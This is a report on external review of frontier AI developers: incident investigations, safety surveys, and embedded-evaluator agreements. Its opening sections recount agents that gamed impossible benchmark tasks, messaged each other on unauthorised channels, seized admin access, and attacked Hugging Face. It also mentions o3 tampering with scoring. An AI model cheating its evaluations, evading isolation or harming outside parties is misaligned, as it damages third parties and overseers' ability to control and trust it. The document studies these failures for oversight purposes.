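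A much larger accident began inside OpenAI in July 2026, when the company set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on hacking exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from the agents' messages and written reasoning.

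The trouble started with impossible exercises. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into in the way the instructions require. Agents given such exercises looked for ways to cheat, then pooled their efforts. They believed that an automated scorer would read their records to check how they had obtained each answer, though OpenAI hadn't included that check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

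METR had publicly and correctly warned of the same tendency 15 months earlier, when it caught o3 tampering with its scoring. Whatever OpenAI did about it, a later and more capable model cheated on a scale that harmed another company. In this case the outside testers found the fault early enough, but the follow-up was inadequate.

OpenAI was slow to notice the attack. Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). There had been earlier signs. In a conference talk, OpenAI said agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. They had also gained administrator access to part of its systems by 26 June.

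A standard review before release would probably have missed all of this. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to put into production, and outside evaluators mostly see models intended for customers. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, but OpenAI had switched off the model's filters against cyber misuse for the exercises. Wijk and colleagues think those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. An accurate test of the version customers get could therefore have been reassuring without showing how the model would behave with the filters off.

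### Six days inside OpenAI

After the attack, OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, work on its premises for six days between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for their analysis.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about what the agents had done and why. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators write that, apart from the gaps marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. It let them quote only 30 snippets of the agents' reasoning in the published report, though their private report had more than 100. They couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI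 had restricted access to it.

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit for the investigators and gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out what was missing, the company invited them back twice, and they eventually had about 1,300 transcripts. They then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check matters because a company can influence an investigation's findings by choosing which records to hand over, even if it alters none of them.

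Six days was too short for the investigators to read all the material themselves. At 250 words a minute, a person needs about 50 hours to read a transcript of a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Three people reading ten hours a day for six days would finish fewer than four transcripts of that length, and many were several times longer. So the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that took them some time to catch, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues write that they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

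They knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate the next incident. They admit that this incentive influenced some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

The agreed questions left out the subjects that matter most for whether something similar will happen again: how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how good its planned fixes were. METR has called for investigations that also cover causes and countermeasures, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of demanding extremely restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent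 investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access given to the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes.

The complaint about the terms is fair, but the report was hardly good publicity for OpenAI. One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. However, Hugging Face had already made the breach public, so OpenAI could no longer stay silent, and a company that cared only about its image might also have called in respected outsiders at that point.

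### Who stopped the releases

In August, after the attack, OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra out of concern that hackers could use it to outrun human defenders, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. It released the model in September. Later that month it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

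AISI had found a similar fault in GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released that model. The two cases are only weak evidence that a company's own tests can stop a release when an outsider's can't. OpenAI's staff may have found something much worse in GPT-6.1, and AISI was cautious about its simulated result.

Being on staff didn't give testers enough influence in April 2025 either, when OpenAI launched the flattering update despite their doubts. Several things had changed by September 2026. The company had promised that a model's behaviour could block its launch, and the whole industry had seen its agents attack another company. The fault in GPT-6.1 also had a name and a recent precedent, so it was harder to dismiss than a feeling that something was slightly off. A month earlier, Wijk and colleagues had published their detailed account of agents exceeding their instructions. It may have given cautious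 people at OpenAI more influence, but nobody has shown that it did.

The outsiders in these cases had no power to stop anything, so they could influence the outcome only by persuading OpenAI. They were more likely to succeed if they reported their findings before the decision and described a fault that the company had already agreed to treat as serious.

### Weak review or useless review

None of these cases is convincing evidence that outside review is useless. Such evidence would require capable outsiders who had enough time and access, examined the right model before the decision, and still made no difference. The o3 evaluation was short and its access limited, and the Hugging Face investigators arrived after the damage was done. The flattery case provides little evidence about outsiders.

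A company may still be at fault when an outside review is too weak or too late, because it usually decides how much time and access the reviewers get. A company that wanted only the reputation for having been reviewed would choose terms much like those METR had for o3. OpenAI's later conduct is some evidence that it wanted more than that. It gave some evaluators access to models' reasoning. It also let the Hugging Face investigators come back with far more data after they criticised the first batch, though it could have stopped after the first two days.

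Stronger review might not have prevented these failures either, and they need different remedies. Another month would have helped METR test o3, but it would not have helped with a research model that no outside evaluator was due to test. To review such a model, outsiders would have to examine training and internal use, as the embedded assessors that Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised might do. Even those assessors could miss a great deal. OpenAI's staff had far better access than any outsider, yet they took a week after the attack ended to connect it with their own agents.

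We also can't tell from these cases how often outside review fails. Journalists heard about the compressed schedules because employees were unhappy, and the July attack became public because it had a victim. If an equally weak review had taken place at a company with loyal staff and no such attack, the only public record would have been a sentence about external testing in a system card.

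## Surveys of what companies test and publish

The cases so far became public because a company, a tester or a journalist chose to describe them. Surveys reduce this selection bias by assessing every company in a sample on the same questions. But most of the answers come from the companies' own documents, such as system cards, safety policies and replies to questionnaires.

### "Silver bullet or security theater"

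In January 2024, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published an early survey, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* They reviewed 104 research papers and six exercises, which covered GPT-4, Bing Chat, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and various models at the hacker conference DEF CON. They compared who did the testing, what resources the testers had, and what happened afterwards, but gave no scores.

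In all six exercises, red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. The organisers published examples of this behaviour in only three. They often gave no details of their fixes and had no standard way to report improvements, so readers frequently couldn't tell whether a fix had worked. None of the six led to a decision to withhold the model.

Six cases are too few to support a firm conclusion from that last result. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of exercises that stop a release could be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level. They weren't a random sample, because Feffer and colleagues searched for published accounts, and a company that quietly abandons a model has little reason to publish one.

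The number of testers is a poor guide to how much of a model they explored. Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and some kept attacking the same kind of weakness because it gave quick results. Two of the companies reported testing for six or seven months before release.

Feffer and colleagues accused only those who present red teaming as a cure for every risk of security theatre. They accepted that companies might be doing effective work in private. All six exercises date from 2023 or earlier, before most of the arrangements with government institutes, but some of the criticism has persisted. In July 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* still described the field as too narrowly focused on technical flaws in models.

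### Promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them the following year. The first commitment was to have both staff and outsiders red-team their models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%.

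External red teaming is one of the 30 indicators, so a company could score 29 out of 30 without hiring any outside red teamers. The overall ranking therefore barely measures outside testing.

The indicator score is also hard to interpret. A company gets the point if its own publications contain enough evidence of external red teaming. A company that scores zero may have done none, or may have done a lot without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues excluded press reports and leaks, partly out of fairness, so each company's score depends on what it chooses to publish.

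A company that scores zero for external red teaming may not have broken its White House commitment. The first seven signatories limited their commitments to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so a company could release a new model weaker than GPT-4 without external red teaming and still comply. The White House later changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best.

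Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making such commitments later report what they did, and in particular whether they acted differently than they would have without the commitments. Crediting the commitments with any effect requires that comparison, and the White House set up no mechanism to collect it.

### Red teaming in safety frameworks

Twelve companies published safety frameworks, their policies for managing catastrophic risks, after promising to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Firm promises scored higher than statements that a company "may consider" something. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%.

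The scores for red teaming were even worse. No company got more than 10% for committing to open-ended red teaming (searching for kinds of risk that nobody has listed in advance), or for committing to use red teamers' findings when it works out how a model could cause harm. OpenAI lists finding new risks as the first purpose of external red teaming, so it is odd that its framework doesn't commit the company to looking for them.

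These scores measure what companies promise, and their practice can be better or worse. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues counted only the commitments in its current framework, because the company might have stopped since. They also note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. SaferAI disclosed a conflict of interest because it had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%.

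Promises can also change after the scoring. Anthropic's 34% was for a policy from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### Two broader indices

The most recent large comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence up to 3 June. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts gave the companies letter grades in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

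Three indicators cover outside scrutiny: testing before release, independent review of the company's own evaluations, and bug bounties. They make up half of the risk assessment area, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+. Despite the shared grade, five named organisations tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, while only one, the UK's AISI, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. One reviewer complained of Anthropic's "minimal external footprint", while another praised its in-house tests. Reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, so a good score for internal work could offset limited outside testing.

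The institute marked independent review as "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies. Outsiders had run their own tests on several of the models, but no company reported that an outsider had checked the accuracy of the company's safety evaluations.

Some indicators have little to do with testing. Companies get credit for answering the institute's questionnaire and for endorsing a 2025 statement that calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The overall grade therefore partly measures how much a company cooperates with the institute and shares its politics. Five of the nine companies answered the questionnaire this time. Five of eight answered it for the previous edition (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*).

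Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) has the narrower aim of scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they publish about their models. The university announced the December edition under the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025). Some of that decline may come from changes to the index. The researchers made several indicators harder to meet and added companies they had not scored before, including DeepSeek and xAI. These changes can lower the average even if no company publishes less. The total score also can't show whether companies became more or less open about outside testing.

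The surveys are also not fully independent of each other. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the Stanford index and the study of the White House commitments, which took its scoring method from an earlier edition of the index. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) disclose in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that Klyman joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators in its own assessment of safety frameworks. Agreement between two of these studies may therefore reflect a single judgement about what a careful company looks like.

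### Outside testing of nine flagship models

The most useful part of the Future of Life Institute's work is the evidence it gave its reviewers, which records who tested each company's flagship model before release and on what terms. The institute drew on system cards and the companies' answers to its questionnaire, so the companies look better in the table below than they would from the cards alone.

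| Model | Outside testers named | Was their access stated? | Longest testing period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | UK AISI | Yes | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, US CAISI, UK AISI | Yes | Two to three weeks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Yes | Two to three weeks |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Eight organisations, including Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio | Yes | Not stated |
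| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | None | No | Not stated |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | None; the company said it had commissioned no such tests | – | – |
| V4 (DeepSeek), Qwen 3.5 Max (Alibaba Cloud), Mistral Large 3 | None | No | Not stated |

The last column gives the longest continuous access any one tester had, so a company could truthfully report three weeks even if every other tester had three days.

The start date of outside testing matters as well as its length. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after a period of broad use inside the company. In its summary, the institute calls OpenAI the only company to disclose how the timing of outside testing related to internal use, but the institute's evidence sheet has an entry for Meta, whose outside tests ended before broad internal use. Meta therefore seems to have done better than OpenAI on this point, but the summary doesn't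 credit it.

The table doesn't show what the testers found or how the company responded, because the institute didn't ask. The institute's definition of good outside testing covers the testers' identity, access, time, pay and freedom to publish. A company would get the same credit whether or not it rebuilt its filters after a bad report.

Two of OpenAI's system cards show why those questions matter. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the index, OpenAI names its outside testers and includes AISI's unfavourable result on supply-chain attacks. This is good disclosure by the table's standards, but OpenAI doesn't connect the result to any change. In the Sora 2 card, OpenAI lists the filters it adjusted but doesn't report what the testers found.

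None of the nine companies reported a human uplift trial of its flagship model, so even the most complete disclosure lacks a direct measurement of marginal risk.

### Results that stay private

OpenAI told the institute that some findings remain internal and that some evaluators prefer this, citing certain tests by the British and American government institutes. Google DeepMind said that it publishes its own high-level summaries and has the final say over what they contain. Governments also withhold work. In 2025, Wired described an unpublished US government report on red teaming.

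Companies and governments have good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, at least until someone fixes it, but that reason doesn't apply to everything they leave out. Feffer and colleagues found no complete account of what the red teaming cost in any of their six cases, though this information would probably be of little use to an attacker. They also wanted companies to name important risks that the testers had knowingly left unexplored. Such a list might help an attacker a little, but it would be more useful to a hospital or bank that needs to know whether anyone tested the model for the risks it faces.

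In these surveys, a company that tests thoroughly but keeps the results private loses points, as does a company that does no testing. A company that publishes only its good results may score higher than both.

### Good scores and safe models

A company that has hired outside red teamers for years without mentioning it could gain the point in Wang and colleagues' study by publishing a single blog post with enough detail, even though the post would not make its models any safer.

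Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could earn credit for committing to outside audits and then choose auditors who lack the necessary expertise or independence. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. One of its reviewers raised the charge of safety washing, saying companies present their products as safer than rivals' even though the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

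In the July index, the institute credited OpenAI with "strong external testing". That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The praise was probably fair, since OpenAI used more outside testers than most of its rivals, but none of them was due to test the research model behind most of the attack. The institute's most relevant warning, which the grades did not show, was that OpenAI should assess the risks of using models internally before broad internal use began, instead of afterwards.

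Publishing scores might still push companies to improve. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, but they acknowledge that it may also encourage impressive promises made for reputation. Reviewers for the July index, the institute's fourth, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as the erosion of the voluntary system before governments had a durable replacement. The index did not prevent these retreats, though companies might have retreated further without it.

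### Whether disclosure has to come first

Defenders of these surveys can reply that nobody will learn what outside review achieves until companies disclose what they do. On this view, a low disclosure score matters even if it proves nothing about safety.

The security firm Socket could criticise OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra as selective only because OpenAI had put the findings it left out in the system card. Only the company knows which flaws its staff had already found.

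Researchers can learn a lot about a released model without the company's help by attacking it and recording how long it takes to break its safeguards. A regulator could also examine a company's records in private. Public disclosure can also show what outside review does, but only if companies disclose the right things. A list of evaluators and their testing dates helps very little. For each serious finding, readers would need to know whether staff already knew about it, what the company changed, and whether anyone attacked the new version. A yes-or-no survey like the one on the White House commitments could easily include these questions.

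New laws also don't clearly require companies to disclose what they changed because of outside evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. The summaries must cover the results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company could meet the last requirement by naming the evaluators and describing their work.

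## What reviewers may see, publish and stop

The terms of a review limit what it can achieve, and outsiders can judge those terms before there are any results. Even skilled evaluators can't tell the public much about how a company trained its model if they see only the finished product and need the company's permission to publish. Many review terms became public in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI invited evaluators to work inside the companies.

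### Levels of access and assurance

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes three levels of access for outsiders who test dangerous capabilities. At AL1, evaluators can send the model prompts and read its answers, but they learn little else about it. At AL2, they can see some of its workings and get substantial information from the company. At AL3, they can examine the model's internals directly and get comprehensive information.

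The level of access matters most for faults that a model might hide. Suppose a model finishes a coding task without sabotaging it. An evaluator at AL1 sees only the good result. If she could also read the model's written reasoning, she might find that it had planned to sabotage the task but decided not to because it suspected a test.

In the same month, Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels for audits, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At the lowest level, auditors examine a system over a limited period. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Assurance levels describe how much confidence evaluators' conclusions deserve, unlike access levels, which describe what evaluators can see. An evaluator with full access to a model for one week can examine it closely but can't know what the company will do with it the week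 after.

Contracts and laws, not the access levels, determine whether evaluators may publish what they find and whether anyone can hold back a model because of it.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that all frontier AI companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that each company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and assess whether models behave as intended, according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in expanding evaluators' access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

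Ongoing access and employee-level access are both demanding standards for outside review. An evaluator with ongoing access can follow a model through training instead of first seeing it two weeks before launch. An employee can read the internal chat, ask a colleague why the team dropped a test, and hear about a problem before anyone has written a report on it.

Outsiders had already worked inside both companies for short periods. In March 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to do something similar at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers were accompanied on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building.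 They found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report.

The public got a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators had agreed not to reveal independently what it had redacted, so readers can't tell whether the missing material is a minor detail or the main finding. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. Both organisations said they expected more transparency in future.

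METR reviewed several companies at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company provided its most capable internal models, their raw reasoning and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. It intends to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not anyone is releasing a model, so the reviews can also cover models that companies use only internally.

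### Anthropic and the evaluator it pays

Six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promises access "comparable to an employee's", including the ability to watch models develop during training and speak directly to staff. Faculty's tasks include red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work.

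Accenture is also a customer of Anthropic and the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. A harsh finding could damage a product that Accenture's staff depend on, and a dispute could strain a relationship worth more to both firms than the evaluation. But a company that uses Claude Code so heavily also has a strong interest in knowing what is wrong with it.

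Anthropic conceded that paying Accenture directly wasn't ideal. It said it would do so because the work was urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The deal is not exclusive, and an evaluator with several clients depends less on each one. Accenture plans to work with other AI developers in similar roles, and Anthropic with other evaluators, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

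On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times lists three minimum conditions from the letter: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on its findings.

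Accenture seems to fail the condition about other business. Direct payment by Anthropic doesn't by itself breach any of the three conditions, since a fixed fee would be the same whatever Faculty found. But a fixed fee for this year's work still leaves the evaluator hoping for next year's contract, and the company can decline to renew it without giving a reason. A five-year plan reduces that pressure at first and increases it towards the end.

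METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. In August 2026, it reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question its independence because it has ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. It is fair to expect disclosure of those ties because they could bias METR's judgement without any payment, though they give Anthropic less control over METR than a contract would.

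### METR's access to Anthropic

In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, since an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

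By 15 October Anthropic had agreed to much more open terms with METR. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover.

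Anthropic is building three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the first do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the third, with employee-like access and similar publication rights.

| | Accenture (Faculty) | METR | SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Red teaming, alignment assessments, tests of safeguards | Risks, incidents and company practices | The chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report |
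| Duration | Five-year investment plan | Not reported | One review, with a possible extension of its access |
| Pay | Anthropic pays directly | METR uses its own funds | Not reported |
| Access | Employee-like access promised in September, more limited in October | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | First tier |
| Publication | More limited rights than METR's in October | No approval needed, narrow redactions | Anthropic must approve |

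The evaluator that Anthropic pays started with less access than the one it doesn't pay. This may change, since Anthropic described all its partnerships except the one with METR as early-stage.

Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the models' internal design). Keeping the architecture secret protects what a rival would most like to steal, but architecture also matters for safety. Some researchers worry that new designs will let models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which would leave monitors with less to read. METR can measure how much a model writes down, but it may not learn about a planned design change before Anthropic has made it.

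In November, METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (the range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and METR warned readers that some of the findings behind its conclusions about risk were missing.

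To its credit, Anthropic allowed an evaluator to publish an alarming conclusion. Other experts can't fully check that conclusion, however, because whether the acceleration continues would depend on the bottlenecks. Readers can still rely on it if they trust METR, but they have less reason to accept it if they share Sacks's doubts.

Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety policy, the company already seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's staff can publish such a view, but none of the rights CNA describes lets them slow anything down because of it.

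### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The dismissals matter for outside review because evaluators learn much from employees, and employees need to know what they can say without losing their jobs.

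OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a 9 October statement in which the company's research leaders said the breach went beyond what the three had described in public. They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

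The three safety researchers OpenAI fired give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

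A Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives more background. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that a technique made Astra more powerful but revealed less of the model's thinking. OpenAI then opened a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to an outside researcher. Balesni says the leak investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to The Information, and the three say they never shared any outside the company.

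OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Wang said the company instead told her she was dismissed for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself.

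OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company may have to dismiss people who leak its secrets, even if they work on safety. But the alleged leaking could also be a pretext, since all three had argued for keeping models' reasoning readable and had raised concerns about designs that might make it unreadable.

The effect on other staff doesn't depend on which account is true. Korbak says former colleagues now fear talking to outsiders. He is not a neutral witness, but an employee who doesn't know which rule the three broke has good reason to be careful. Korbak wants clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic has partly done this by telling employees to share information with METR, except in listed categories such as model architecture.

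### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce evaluate models, while Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. OpenAI says that, depending on the task, assessors will receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as training checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems.

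| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | Not reported | Six weeks from early December | Not reported |
| Scope | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
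| Pay | Not reported | METR says it takes no money from AI companies | None, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Not reported |
| Choice of staff | Team of six, choice not reported | Not reported | OpenAI approves each person | Not reported |
| Access to employees | Pre-approved staff, others only after telling OpenAI | Not reported | Pre-approved researchers | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
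| Redaction | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
| Publication | Two reports | Findings after redaction | One report, without results on internal-only models | Findings as the work goes on |
| Escalation | Not reported | Not reported | OpenAI's executives, then a board committee | Not reported |

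Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of any of the four agreements. Transluce staff will work on site and review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access as they go, and OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce plans to publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It warns that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee.

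The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. This restriction is serious because the attack on Hugging Face came mostly from such a model. If Transluce finds that the tests work well on released models but badly on an internal one, it can publish only the results for the released models.

The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take complaints directly to the committee. Nathan Labenz, the early GPT-4 tester, found that OpenAI's board apparently knew nothing of the model's jailbreaks, so this is an improvement. Transluce can't stop a release itself, but OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay one until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

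Apollo's agreement has an unusual rule that Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. The rule would apply, for example, if an engineer mentioned over lunch that a monitor was switched off for a week. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The refusal is informative, as silence is in Grossman's model, because readers can ask what the company had to hide. By contrast, the evaluators in the summer pilot couldn't even say independently what OpenAI had removed.

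Apollo will also have far more time than it had for its three-day evaluation of GPT-6 Astra. It will check four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. The claim about internal use is much harder to check from outside, so embedding helps most with that claim.

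METR's task is to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed during the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for its results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. A second, broader assessment of monitoring depends on an agreement about its scope.

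Goodfire may get the deepest technical access, because its method requires examining the models' internals. But its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve models. thezvi compares this to contract work for OpenAI and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. That refusal suggests some independence. Goodfire's work could still make models safer, but it is not well described as an audit of OpenAI.

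### Whether OpenAI diluted its pledge

Critics objected within a day. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Korbak called Altman's promise of "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back.

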